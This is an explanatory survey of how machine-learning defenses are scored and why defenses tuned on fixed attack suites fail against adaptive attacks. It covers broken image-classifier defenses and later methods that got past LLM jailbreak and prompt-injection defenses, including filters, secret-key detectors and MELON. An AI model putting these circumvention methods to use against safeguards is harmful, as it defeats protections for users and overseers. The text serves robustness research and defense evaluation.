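# Defenses Tuned Against Fixed Attack Suites and Their Collapse Under Adaptive Attacks

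## How a robustness rate is measured, and what a fixed attack suite leaves out

In machine learning security, a defense is anything a developer adds to a model to make attacks fail: further training, an instruction in the prompt, a filter on inputs or outputs, or external rules that limit what the model can do. Researchers usually score a defense by running a list of known attacks against it and counting how many succeed. AI agents that design defenses now use the same count as their target. The agent changes a method, reruns the list, keeps the change if fewer attacks succeed, and repeats. Engineers call this hill-climbing.

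A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse. The attacker is the user, who might wrap the request in a story, encode it, or have a program search for wording that makes the model answer.

In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in text that an assistant reads on its user's behalf, such as an e-mail or a web page, and the model follows them against the user's interest. Prompt injections and jailbreaks overlap, and people distinguish them differently. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in a survey of jailbreak research on AI agents, count an injection as a jailbreak only when it bypasses an explicit safety policy. Their survey excludes injections that only divert the model to another permitted task.

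Most of the vocabulary for judging defenses comes from research on adversarial images. An attacker alters the pixels of a picture so slightly that a person sees the same picture, but an image classifier gives it the wrong label. Researchers cap the size of the alteration, and one common cap lets each pixel move by at most 8/256 of its full range.

### From a request to a rate

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts in which the attack gets the forbidden result, so a lower rate is better for the defender. To measure it for jailbreaks, a tester starts with a set of harmful requests. An attack transforms each request, for instance by adding text to it. The defended model responds, and a judge (a person, a keyword list or another language model) decides whether the attack succeeded. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes roughly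 this procedure and adds an easily overlooked step, the rule for combining the judge's decisions into one number.

A common rule counts a request as broken if any attempt on it worked. With n requests and up to K attempts at each:

ASR = (1/n) × Σᵢ [1 if the judge accepts at least one of the K responses to request i, otherwise 0]

The attack success rate over K attempts is the share of requests, not responses, for which at least one attempt succeeds, so it rises with K even when the attack gets no better. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − 0.99ᴷ, or about 60% for 90 attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives this calculation and also reports an experiment that sent 50 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to Llama 2, a small open model from 2023. One attempt per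 request produced no successes. After 100 attempts per request, a language model acting as judge counted half the requests as broken, and a keyword list counted all of them. Some of that rise may be judging error, because a judge that makes occasional mistakes has 100 chances to wrongly count each request as broken.

An attack's measured success rate can depend more on the choice of judge than on anything else. The simplest method is a keyword list, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight attacks on three small open models and scored the replies by several methods. One attack, which translates the request into languages with little training data, succeeded 96.0% of the time by the keyword list and 2.7% of the time by the language-model judge. For at least one of the three models, the gap arose because 31 of its 50 final replies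 just translated the request back into English, which neither refuses the request nor helps anyone carry it out.

Testers check automated judges against people. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defenses that screen the user's input, three annotators reviewed a subset of the automated labels and settled disagreements by majority vote. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports agreement of 0.823 among the annotators of one dataset on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is decent, but the annotators still disagreed on some labels, so some of a judge's apparent mistakes are cases where the correct label is unclear.

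For image classifiers, it is trivial to judge whether an attack succeeded, because the label is either right or wrong. Papers in that field tend to report accuracy under attack rather than attack success rate, so a higher number is better for the defender.

### A fixed suite from 2026

A fixed attack suite is a list of attacks, or of prompts they produced, that the tester chose before the defense existed and does not change in response to it. In a recent example, Mia and colleagues tested 16 published jailbreak defenses on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, along with the same model with no defense. They ran nine attacks against each: AutoDAN, PAIR, TAP, GCG, Cipher, DeepInception, CodeChameleon, ICA and Jailbroken. The requests were the first 50 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a public list, which makes 7,650 combinations of defense, attack and request. Another language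 model judged the replies, with manual verification.

Separately, they gave each defended system 250 harmless prompts and counted full or partial refusals. Refusing harmless requests, or over-refusal, is the easiest way to lower an ASR, so the two numbers should be read together.

| Defense | Average ASR, nine attacks | Highest ASR for one attack | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 76% (AutoDAN) | 8.0% |
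| ICD (sample refusals in the prompt) | 20.2% | 66% (AutoDAN) | 7.2% |
| SmoothLLM (random changes to the prompt) | 20.0% | 60% (CodeChameleon) | 10.0% |
| SafeProbing (checks during generation) | 5.1% | 18% (TAP) | 6.4% |
| JBShield (steers internal representations) | 3.6% | 20% (AutoDAN) | 87.6% |
| Paraphrase (rewords the prompt) | 0.7% | 2% (three attacks) | 33.2% |
| Prompt Guard | 0.0% | 0% | 100.0% |

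Prompt Guard blocked every attack, but it is useless in this set-up because it also rejected every harmless prompt. ICD's results are more instructive because it stopped GCG, Cipher and ICA completely, yet AutoDAN still succeeded on two requests in three.

The average also depends on which attacks are on the list. Of the nine attacks, GCG never worked on the undefended model and ICA worked on only one request in 50. Without these two, the undefended average would be about 43% instead of 34%. GCG dates from 2023, and newer models resist it, but leaving an old attack on the list makes every defense look slightly better.

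People use suites like this largely because a fixed list, once built, spares them the slow work of writing a fresh attack for each defense. With 16 defenses, that work means understanding and running each one properly. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) mentions that in one re-examination of image defenses, the analysts spent five times longer rebuilding the defenses than attacking them. The paper also estimates that for every ten papers proposing a defense, only one set out to re-test earlier ones.

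A fixed suite also makes defenses comparable, provided each attack is run with the same effort. Every row of the table faced the same requests, attacks and judge, and a second laboratory can repeat the run. But in one of the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, an attack that rewrites prompts led DeepInception by 32 percentage points under the original settings and trailed it by 50 after they changed how many responses each could draw and how many parallel searches the rewriting attack ran. So two suites that list the same attacks may not measure the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another.

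A fixed attack suite is attractive for tuning a defense because a developer or an agent can rerun it after every change and get a robustness rate the same day.

### Who the attacker is supposed to be

No defense stops an attacker who can do anything, such as edit the model's weights. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which states the limits on what an attacker may know and change and what resources they may use. Carlini and colleagues divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They treat it as part of the defense itself, because without one no experiment could prove the claim wrong. An attack must stay within the stated limits to refute the claim. If a developer claims robustness only to changes below a certain size, a larger change that fools the model may be worth knowing about, but it doesn't refute the claim.

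Attackers are usually classed as white-box or black-box according to what they know. A white-box attacker has full access to the model and the defense, including the weights. A black-box attacker cannot see inside, but the term covers a range of access. The attacker may be able to send queries, and may see either the model's probabilities or only its final answer. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) object that researchers use these terms to mean slightly different things. They prefer to list what the attacker has access to: the architecture, the weights, the training algorithm and data, the randomness at test time, and queries. They think any compelling threat model should grant at least the architecture, the training algorithm and queries.

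Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule from cryptography, tells the designer to assume that the enemy knows how the system works. A defender may keep a small secret, like a key, if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't extract it by querying, but the method itself doesn't count as such a secret. The assumption is realistic for language-model defenses, since their inventors publish the methods in papers, often with code.

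Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one "constructed after a defense has been completely specified". The attacker uses knowledge of the defense, and only the threat model restricts what he does. So if a developer patches the defense after a bad result, the old attack no longer counts as adaptive, and the tester has to think again about the new version. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to scoring a model on its test data, which is done after the design is final.

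Some attacks on a standard list do react to their target. PAIR, for example, uses a second language model to refine its prompt after each reply, so it gets some feedback from the defense when run against the defended system. This adaptation is weak because PAIR's strategy and budget are still those chosen for models without the defense. Carlini and colleagues argue, in work on images, that researchers tuned every existing attack against the defenses of the time, so there's a good chance it will work badly or not at all on a new defense, for reasons that have little to do with safety. A defense may break an attack's search procedure without fixing the underlying weakness.

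### The average attack and the worst one

Suppose a tester does have several attacks. How should they combine into one number? Let f(a(x)) be 1 if the defended model still gives the right answer on input x after attack a, and 0 if the attack worked. One habit is to average each attack over all inputs and quote the most damaging average:

minₐ meanₓ f(a(x))

Athalye and colleagues recommend swapping the order. For each input, take whichever attack does best on that input, and average afterwards:

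meanₓ minₐ f(a(x))

The second figure can never be higher than the first, and it is closer to what an attacker would achieve, because an attacker can use a different method on each request.

Suppose three attacks are each run on the same 100 requests. Each succeeds on 10, and no request falls to more than one attack. The average attack success rate and the best single attack's rate are both 10%, but an attacker who tries all three succeeds on 30 requests, so the per-request worst case is 30%. If all three attacks succeeded on the same 10 requests, the worst case would be 10% and the other two rates would not change, so those two rates alone can't distinguish the two situations.

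Carlini and colleagues say that for images, the strongest single attack's success rate is often very close to the per-input worst-case rate, presumably because one well-tuned search tends to find whatever the others find. There's less reason to expect this of jailbreak suites, which mix quite different tricks. The table from Mia and colleagues gives a rate for each attack and an average, but no per-request worst case. That worst case must be at least the strongest attack's rate and at most the sum of all nine rates. It is therefore between 18% and 46% for SafeProbing, which averages 5.1%, and at least 66% for ICD, which averages 20.2%.

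Suppose someone reads the paper describing the defense in the three-attack example, writes a fourth attack with that defense in mind, and succeeds on 90 of the 100 requests. The average success rate over the four attacks is now 30%, and the per-request worst case is at least 90%. The defense has not changed, and the earlier figures were correct for the three attacks tested, but they gave very little information about a fourth. Adding six more attacks that never work would lower the average over all ten to 12%, but the worst case would still be at least 90%. In 2025, researchers attacked twelve published language-model defenses in much the same way.

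Tuning a defense against a fixed suite widens the gap between its score and its robustness to the most damaging attack the threat model allows. When a developer adjusts a defense until its score on a known suite looks good, the suite has effectively become training data. The score then estimates only how well the defense handles those attacks, on similar requests and at the same budgets, and even that estimate tends to be too high if the developer kept the best of many noisy tries. Tuning selects for defenses that stop the listed attacks, whether or not they stop others. A filter that has learned to recognize AutoDAN's prompts may get the same score as a model that no longer has the harmful behavior. In adversarial training, where the developer trains a model on attacked inputs, Carlini and colleagues similarly warn that testing with the attack used in training probably overstates robustness,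 even if that attack was the strongest one known beforehand.

An average over well-known attacks seems a fair measure of robustness against the many real attackers who copy a prompt from a forum and give up when it fails. A provider that suspends accounts after repeated violations also limits how many tries an attacker gets, so a query budget may belong more naturally in the threat model of a chatbot than in that of an image classifier, where Athalye and colleagues rejected artificial caps on computing power. Neither point supports a claim of robustness to attackers in general, because one persistent person can find an attack that works and share it on the forum.

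A few hundred random trials are enough to estimate an average, but random sampling can't establish the worst case. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails on one in a billion random inputs, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Attackers don't choose inputs at random, so testers have to search for the worst input, and they can never be sure they've found it. Even a careful adaptive evaluation therefore gives only a lower bound on the ASR a better attacker might reach, and a fixed suite usually gives a much looser one.

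## Image-classifier defenses broken between 2017 and 2020

Researchers first documented the gap between good scores on known attacks and real robustness in image classification. Three re-evaluations, published in 2017, 2018 and 2020, tested 32 proposed defenses and bypassed 30 of them, at least in part. Nicholas Carlini was an author of all three, so they share a method and a point of view.

Most of the tests used three public image collections. MNIST contains small grayscale images of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains small color photographs in ten categories, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in many more.

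Nearly all the attacks follow a gradient. A classifier gives every label a score, and someone who has the weights can calculate how the scores would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Those rates of change make up the gradient. The attack shifts every pixel a little in the direction that favors wrong labels over the correct one, recalculates the gradient and shifts again, pulling the picture back whenever the total change exceeds the cap. The standard version, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats this for tens or hundreds of steps. The attacker also has to choose a loss function, the quantity that the steps are meant to increase, and a bad choice can make the attack fail.

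### Ten detectors

By 2017 several groups had turned to detecting and rejecting altered images instead of trying to classify them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such methods against up to three attackers each. One attacker didn't know the detector existed, one knew everything about it, and one knew the method but had to train a copy on separate data.

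Two of the methods trained a neural network to tell ordinary images from images altered by an attack on the undefended classifier. On MNIST, these detectors caught 98.5% and 98% of new images from a strong attack when the attacker ignored the detectors. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack on the classifier and detector together, and it succeeded every time. The average change to the image grew from 2.05 to 2.26 for one method and 2.31 for the other, an increase of about a tenth.

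Some of the other methods had looked better than they were because they were tested on weak attacks. A detector that uses the outputs of the classifier's inner layers caught 99% of images from simple attacks. On a stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also rejected 28% of ordinary images. Another method relied on a statistical difference between natural and altered images, which turned out to come from MNIST's border pixels. These are almost always exactly zero in the originals, and attacks tend to make them slightly nonzero. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10.

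Five of the ten methods added no robustness against an attacker who knew about them, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. The best method randomly switches off parts of the network and rejects a picture if the answers vary too much. It still caught 60% of the images altered by the first adaptive attack. An evaluator who had stopped there would have reported a fairly robust defense. Carlini and Wagner worked out that their loss function was hard to optimize, wrote another, and fooled the defense 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the attack needed changes about five times larger, but people still couldn't see them.

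Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten methods because they came without code, so some of the weakness could in principle come from the rebuilding. That seems unlikely for the trained detectors, which performed as reported until the attacker took them into account.

### How hiding the gradient raises the score

A defense can also score well by making the gradient useless. Researchers call this gradient masking, and Athalye and colleagues call it "obfuscated gradients" when the defense's design causes it.

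Thermometer encoding, a defense from 2018, replaces each pixel's brightness, a number between 0 and 1, with a row of ones and zeros. On a ten-step scale, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A brightness of 0.68 gives the same row, so the classifier's scores don't change and their slope is zero. The row changes abruptly when the brightness passes 0.7, but the slope at 0.66 doesn't reflect that. A standard attack uses the slope to decide how to change the picture, so it stays near the original and fails. The tester then counts the picture as safe, even though altered pictures that fool the classifier still exist within the permitted distance.

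An attacker can run the real defense but compute gradients as if its step function were smooth. Thermometer encoding had kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attack its developers wrote for the encoded pixels. Athalye and colleagues used the smooth approximation to reduce that to 0%.

Randomness can also hide the gradient, because a gradient computed under one random setting may be wrong under the next. A very long chain of calculations can hide it too, because the gradient shrinks to almost zero or becomes extremely large.

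A classifier's gradient can be hidden without changing any of its answers. Multiplying all of its scores by a large constant leaves every label the same. But the usual loss function converts scores into probabilities, so the winning probability rounds to 1 and the gradient rounds to zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a CIFAR-10 model with naturally large scores. It classified 81.30% of unaltered pictures correctly, and 79.67% under a gradient attack with the usual loss. When they switched to a loss that ignores the scale of the scores, accuracy fell to 41.16%. In this case the model's developers had tested properly and reported 43.17%.

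Evaluators can notice hidden gradients because the results stop making sense. Athalye and colleagues list several signs:

- Attacks that can't see inside the model do better than attacks that can. Pictures made on a different model cut one thermometer-encoded classifier to 67%, while its developers' white-box attack left it at 80%.
- One big step works better than many small ones.
- Random guessing finds altered pictures that the gradient attack missed.
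- A larger permitted change doesn't produce more successes, or an unlimited change doesn't produce 100%.

A 2019 defense built on error-correcting codes failed the last check in its developers' own results. They reported nearly 40% accuracy when each pixel could change by up to half the full brightness range. An attacker with that much freedom can turn every picture the same flat grey, so a classifier choosing among ten equally common labels can't be right more than about 10% of the time. The developers had cited the same results as evidence that the defense didn't rely on gradient masking, because accuracy fell as the allowed changes grew.

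The signs don't catch everything. A defense can pass all of these checks and still fall to a better loss function.

### Nine defenses from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined all nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. One of the nine described a detection method not proposed as a defense. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The table mixes datasets and perturbation sizes, so its rows are not directly comparable.

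| Defense | Developers' result | Accuracy left | What hid the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% | Steps in the input |
| Input transformations (for example, rebuilding the picture from clean patches) | Over 60% | 0% | Steps and randomness |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | Own adaptive attack never succeeded | 5% | A nearest-neighbor search |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Tested with one-step attacks only | 0% | Randomness |
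| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% | Randomness |
| PixelDefend (moves the picture toward likelier ones) | 46% | 9% | A long calculation |
| Defense-GAN (the same idea, on MNIST) | Attack success of 30% at most | 55% | A long calculation |
| Cascade adversarial training | 16% | 15% | Nothing |
| Adversarial training | Claim held | 47% | Nothing |

The developers of random resizing had dismissed an attack that averages over many random settings as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack, and it succeeded on every image.

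### Why adversarial training held up

The version of adversarial training that survived, by Madry and colleagues, keeps the correct label on each attacked picture and solves this problem for the weights θ:

min over θ of the average, over training pictures x with label y, of [ max over changes δ within the cap of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ]

At every training step, the inner maximization uses the PGD attack to search for the change to the image that most increases the current model's loss, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to withstand that change. The next step runs a new search against the adjusted model, so memorizing earlier attack images doesn't help.

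The two MNIST detectors from 2017 also trained on attacked images, but their developers had generated those images beforehand, using a different model. The networks only had to learn what those images had in common. After training, an attacker could run a new search against the finished model, and nothing in training had prepared the model for that.

Cascade adversarial training generates strong attack images once, on a first model, and adds them to the training set of a second model, which otherwise trains on quick one-step attacks. Its developers tested it with a strong attack and reported 16% accuracy at a perturbation cap of 0.015. Full adversarial training, which repeats the search for strong attacks throughout training, keeps over 70% at that cap. The two methods differ in other ways, but the comparison fits the idea that repeating the search matters.

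Adversarial training survived in the sense that its reported score was about right, but the defended model still misclassified more than half of attacked images. In Croce and Hein's later test, the CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 87.14% of unaltered images and 44.04% of attacked ones, compared with the 47.04% the original paper had reported under attack.

Its robustness also depends on which changes the inner search covers. If the search allows only a small change to each pixel, the model is never trained on pictures in which a few pixels change a lot. Athalye and colleagues cite work showing that models trained this way have only limited robustness against attacks that measure the size of the change differently.

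Adversarial training also needs a strong attack in its inner search for adversarial examples, so it can't fix a defense that hides gradients. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had 80% accuracy under its developers' attack but 30% under the new attack, well below adversarial training alone. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training. Developers of some 2026 language-model defenses use the same training loop, with an attacker that is also a model being trained.

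### Thirteen defenses whose developers knew better

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then chose thirteen recent defenses from leading conferences and got past all of them. The table gives accuracy under attack, on CIFAR-10 unless noted.

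| Defense | Under the developers' tests | Under the new attack | What the first tests got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | 13.1%; 50.0% with adversarial training | 0%; 0.16% | Followed a gradient that the design had destroyed |
| The Odds Are Odd (flags pictures whose scores shift under noise) | Caught 71.4% of attacks | Caught none | Attack pictures had telltale high confidence |
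| Generative classifier | Above 0% even for very large changes | 0% | Aimed at four terms when one decided the label |
| Sparse Fourier transform (compresses the picture; MNIST) | Over 75% with 55 pixels changed | Median attack changed 14.8 pixels, about the same as with no defense | Ignored the compression step |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | 24% | Under 0.5% | Used the usual loss on a model trained with another |
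| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% | Unstable arithmetic |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% | Stopped after 10 steps |
| EMPIR (a vote among low-precision models) | 13.5% at a cap of 0.1 | 1.5% at a cap of 0.031 | No attack designed for the vote |
| Temporal dependency (speech recognition) | Few attacks succeeded | All succeeded, with slightly larger changes | Probably a faulty attack |
| Mixup inference (blends in other pictures) | About 57% | 43.9%, against 42.5% with no defense | Averaged failed attacks |
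| ME-Net (drops pixels and rebuilds the picture) | 35%; 50% with adversarial training | 15%; 32% | Didn't average over the randomness |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training (one detector per label) | 30% and 55% for two versions | 11% and 37% | Spent effort on detectors that didn't matter |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (a detector) | Attacks succeeded 8.5% to 32% of the time in one setting | 0%, with no attacks caught | Four conflicting goals in one attack |

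Tramèr and colleagues chose these defenses for variety, so their success against all thirteen doesn't show what share of defenses fail in general. They also slightly overstate the developers' efforts, since their own accounts of the sparse Fourier transform, the Max-Mahalanobis loss and EMPIR mention no explicit adaptive evaluation. But they offered their code or adversarial images to the developers of all thirteen defenses, and the developers of twelve confirmed the results.

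Existing techniques were enough to break these defenses. Ensemble diversity, which trains several models to disagree with one another, was broken mostly by adjusting the attack and running it for longer. Tripling the attack's step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running 50 steps cut it to 20%, and 250 steps to 10%. Repeating the attack three times lowered it to 7%, and a different kind of attack brought it to 0%.

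Asymmetrical adversarial training is the most worrying case for anyone who evaluates their own defense. Its developers had written a sensible adaptive attack, the design showed no sign of gradient masking, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected the defense to hold. The attack's only real flaw was that it tried to raise the detector scores for every wrong label when it needed to raise only one. Correcting this cut one version's accuracy from 30% to 11%.

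### k-Winners-Take-All, step by step

k-Winners-Take-All changes how signals pass through a neural network. In each layer, only the strongest signals go on to the next one (a tenth of them, in the version that Tramèr and colleagues tested) and the rest become zero. A tiny change to the picture alters which signals make the cut, so the output jumps about. The developers wanted this. They designed the network so that its gradient would be worthless to an attacker. Earlier work had called this approach a basic flaw, so a success here would have upset the accepted view.

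The developers tested the defense on CIFAR-10, with each pixel allowed to change by at most 8/255. They ran several gradient attacks once each, for 20 to 40 steps. They also tried transfer attacks, which create the altered images using a separately trained copy of the model, and described these as the strongest attack available to someone without the weights. The model kept 13.1% accuracy with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training.

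Tramèr and colleagues objected that transfer attacks are often weak, because networks with the same design can differ greatly inside. A better test for a model with useless gradients is to query it directly. They started with ordinary PGD but ran 400 steps. The loss fluctuated without rising reliably, and the attack seemed to find adversarial images by luck.

They then plotted how the model's preference for the correct label changed as they moved away from a picture in a random direction, by at most 0.1% of the brightness range. The plot showed flat stretches with sudden jumps between them. The gradient was accurate only within each flat stretch, whose edge was a tiny distance away.

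So they measured the slope over a wider area. At each step they made 20,000 random changes to the picture, each roughly as large as the cap allowed, and averaged the results to smooth out the jumps and find the general direction. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary model and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. Plain adversarial training on the same type of network keeps over 40%, so adding k-Winners-Take-All removed almost all of the protection it was supposed to improve.

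This attack takes about two million calculations per picture, but the developers had claimed robustness to changes of a certain size without limiting the attacker's computation.

### A standard strong attack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to give all developers the same good test, after finding that even papers that tried to follow published guidelines could get the evaluation wrong. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, so the developer has nothing to tune. Two are improved forms of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the usual loss and one with a loss that ignores the scale of the classifier's scores. The third looks for the smallest change to the image that gives it another label. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without using gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds.

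Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. Accuracy under attack was lower than originally reported for all but one model, where the difference was 0.03 points. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. One CIFAR-10 model fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%. On that model, the attack using the standard cross-entropy loss left accuracy at 69.62% and Square Attack left it at 66.77%, so neither would have cast much doubt on the reported figure, but each of the other two attacks brought accuracy below 30%. Several defenses reported to beat adversarial training were weaker than Madry and colleagues' original version, and the best performers were mostly variations on it.

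AutoAttack has clear gaps. It left a k-Winners-Take-All model with 18.50% accuracy, while an attack written for that defense left 0.16%. It also can't be applied directly to defenses that detect and reject images. Tramèr and colleagues counted four defenses that both they and the AutoAttack group had tested, and AutoAttack only partly broke two that they had broken completely. On ME-Net with adversarial training, however, AutoAttack left 26.3% accuracy and their hand-made attack left 32%, although the two groups may have tested different trained models.

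From this experience Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". They support this with an informal rule that for any attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it. The rule is convincing for a fixed program such as AutoAttack, whose settings a defender can study in advance, but it doesn't show that no program could read a new defense and write a new attack for it. In 2020 only people could do that. AI agents have since broken image defenses too.

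In *RobustBench* (2020), Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues used AutoAttack to build a public leaderboard of image models. The paper reports evaluations of more than 120 models, and over 80 are available to download. They expected people to design defenses to suit AutoAttack, so they invited outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, especially for models whose AutoAttack results looked too good. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard shows each defense's accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known estimate from any attack. That paper also replaced Croce and Hein's manual choice of attacks with an automatic search for good combinations, though a combination found this way is also a fixed suite until someone repeats the search.

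*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the standard test is too harsh. It reports that at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, even simple detectors spot AutoAttack's images almost perfectly, so these attacks would rarely work in practice. This is a weak argument in the models' favor, because an attacker who knows about a detector can usually get around it, as the detectors of 2017 showed. The paper also finds that AutoAttack becomes less effective as image resolution rises, which is a more serious problem because a high score on large images may partly reflect a weaker attack.

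AutoAttack is still in regular use. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (July 2026) ran it on 1,024 images per model and calls it a popular benchmark. The paper presents AutoAttack as a response to the 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues, which ask for varied attacks, a check that each attack has run long enough, and adaptation to the defense. AutoAttack automates the first two, but evaluators still have to adapt the attacks themselves.

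## Twelve language-model defenses attacked again in 2025

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve language-model defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, much as earlier re-evaluations had tested defenses for image classifiers. They got past most of the twelve more than 90% of the time, although the developers of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero.

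The paper's fourteen authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich. Two of them, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, also co-wrote the 2020 study of thirteen image defenses, so the new paper shares that study's method and much of its outlook. USENIX Security, a leading security conference, included the paper in its 2026 program.

### How the attacks worked

The attackers had one of three levels of access: white-box, black-box with the probabilities for each word of the reply, or black-box with the reply alone.

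Nasr and colleagues also assume that the attacker has a lot of computing power. A low limit would have confused whether a defense works with how much computing power it takes to break.

All four kinds of attacker followed the same general loop. They proposed candidate texts, tried them on the defended system, scored the responses, and used the best candidates to write new ones.

Gradient attacks on text are borrowed from attacks on images, but they work less smoothly because a token (the word or word fragment that a model reads as one unit) can only be swapped for another, whereas a pixel can be made slightly brighter. The attack has to estimate from the gradient which swaps might help and then test them. Nasr and colleagues used a gradient attack on only one of the twelve defenses.

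In the reinforcement-learning attacks, used against four of the defenses, a second language model was trained to write attacks and rewarded for the ones that came closest to working. It had 32 sessions per example, with five attempts in each, and saw the reply and a score after every attempt. It also received the methods section of the paper describing the defense.

Nasr and colleagues ran the search attack, which trains no model, on the other eight defenses. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote eight new attempts at a time, using earlier attempts and their results. A critic model graded each attempt from 1 to 10, and the program kept a varied pool of good ones. The attack could use at most 800 queries per scenario.

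More than 500 people also took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They wrote their attacks by hand, watched the model's reasoning and actions, and tried again. The organizers didn't tell them which systems had a defense.

### Results by type of defense

Nasr and colleagues ran the search attack against eight defenses, all on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model does simulated office work, such as reading a calendar or sending e-mail, while some of the text it reads contains planted instructions. The attack succeeds if the model carries out the planted task. They used 80 pairs of a user's task and a planted one.

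Spotlighting marks external text so the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the external text. Reported attack success rates were as low as about 1% for both defenses against AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search attack raised them to more than 95%. *Heads of Security* (2026) found a milder version of the same problem on another benchmark, InjecAgent, without any search. A reminder of the user's task cut the success rate of a basic injection from 46% to 10%, but a strengthened injection still succeeded 59% of the time.

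Other developers train the model on known attacks. For MetaSecAlign, they take ordinary instructions, use a fixed template to insert a second instruction into the accompanying data, and train the model to prefer the answer that ignores it. The reported attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2%, but the search attack raised it to 96%. StruQ, an earlier defense of the same kind, failed in every case Nasr and colleagues tested. Circuit Breakers trains a model to stop answering when its internal signals resemble those behind harmful answers. The reinforcement-learning attack got past it on 100% of the requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests.

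Nasr and colleagues explain the failures by analogy with adversarial training on images, which worked only when the developer searched for new attacks inside the training loop. MetaSecAlign used the same template throughout training.

Filters are separate models that screen what the main model reads or writes. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers trained on examples of ordinary and malicious text, while Model Armor is a proprietary Google service. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main model, the search attack succeeded at least 90% of the time against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. The attacker could see each filter's verdict and confidence score, which helps a lot because a falling score shows that an attempt is getting closer. Many of the successful texts looked like routine office notes, so a filter that caught them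 would also have to reject many real ones.

Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text. If the text distracts the detector, the key doesn't appear and the system rejects the text. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker to redirect a model from one classification task to another, for example from judging sentiment to spotting spam, while the detector still repeated the key. The redirected model was over 80% accurate on the attacker's task, about the same as with no defense.

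MELON runs the model twice, once with the user's request and once with a harmless request to summarize the same material. An action taken in both runs presumably came from the material, since the second run lacked the user's request. Without any information about MELON, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time on Llama-3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, by finding texts that the model obeyed only in the run with the user's request. An attacker with the paper and the code found this method quickly and succeeded 95% of the time.

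### The same defense on different models

The headline figures don't show how much the results depend on the model behind the defense. The table gives the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attack template, then that of the search attack. The last column is the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed with each defense in place.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama-3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign 70B | Tasks completed (Gemini) |
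|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 100% | 5% → 96% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 28% → 99% | 1% → 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 25% → 100% | 4% → 99% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 31% → 94% | 6% → 94% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 99% | 4% → 95% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 33% → 82% | 4% → 82% | 59% |
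| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 1% → 61% | 0% → 64% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 23% → 95% | 0% → 84% | 58% |

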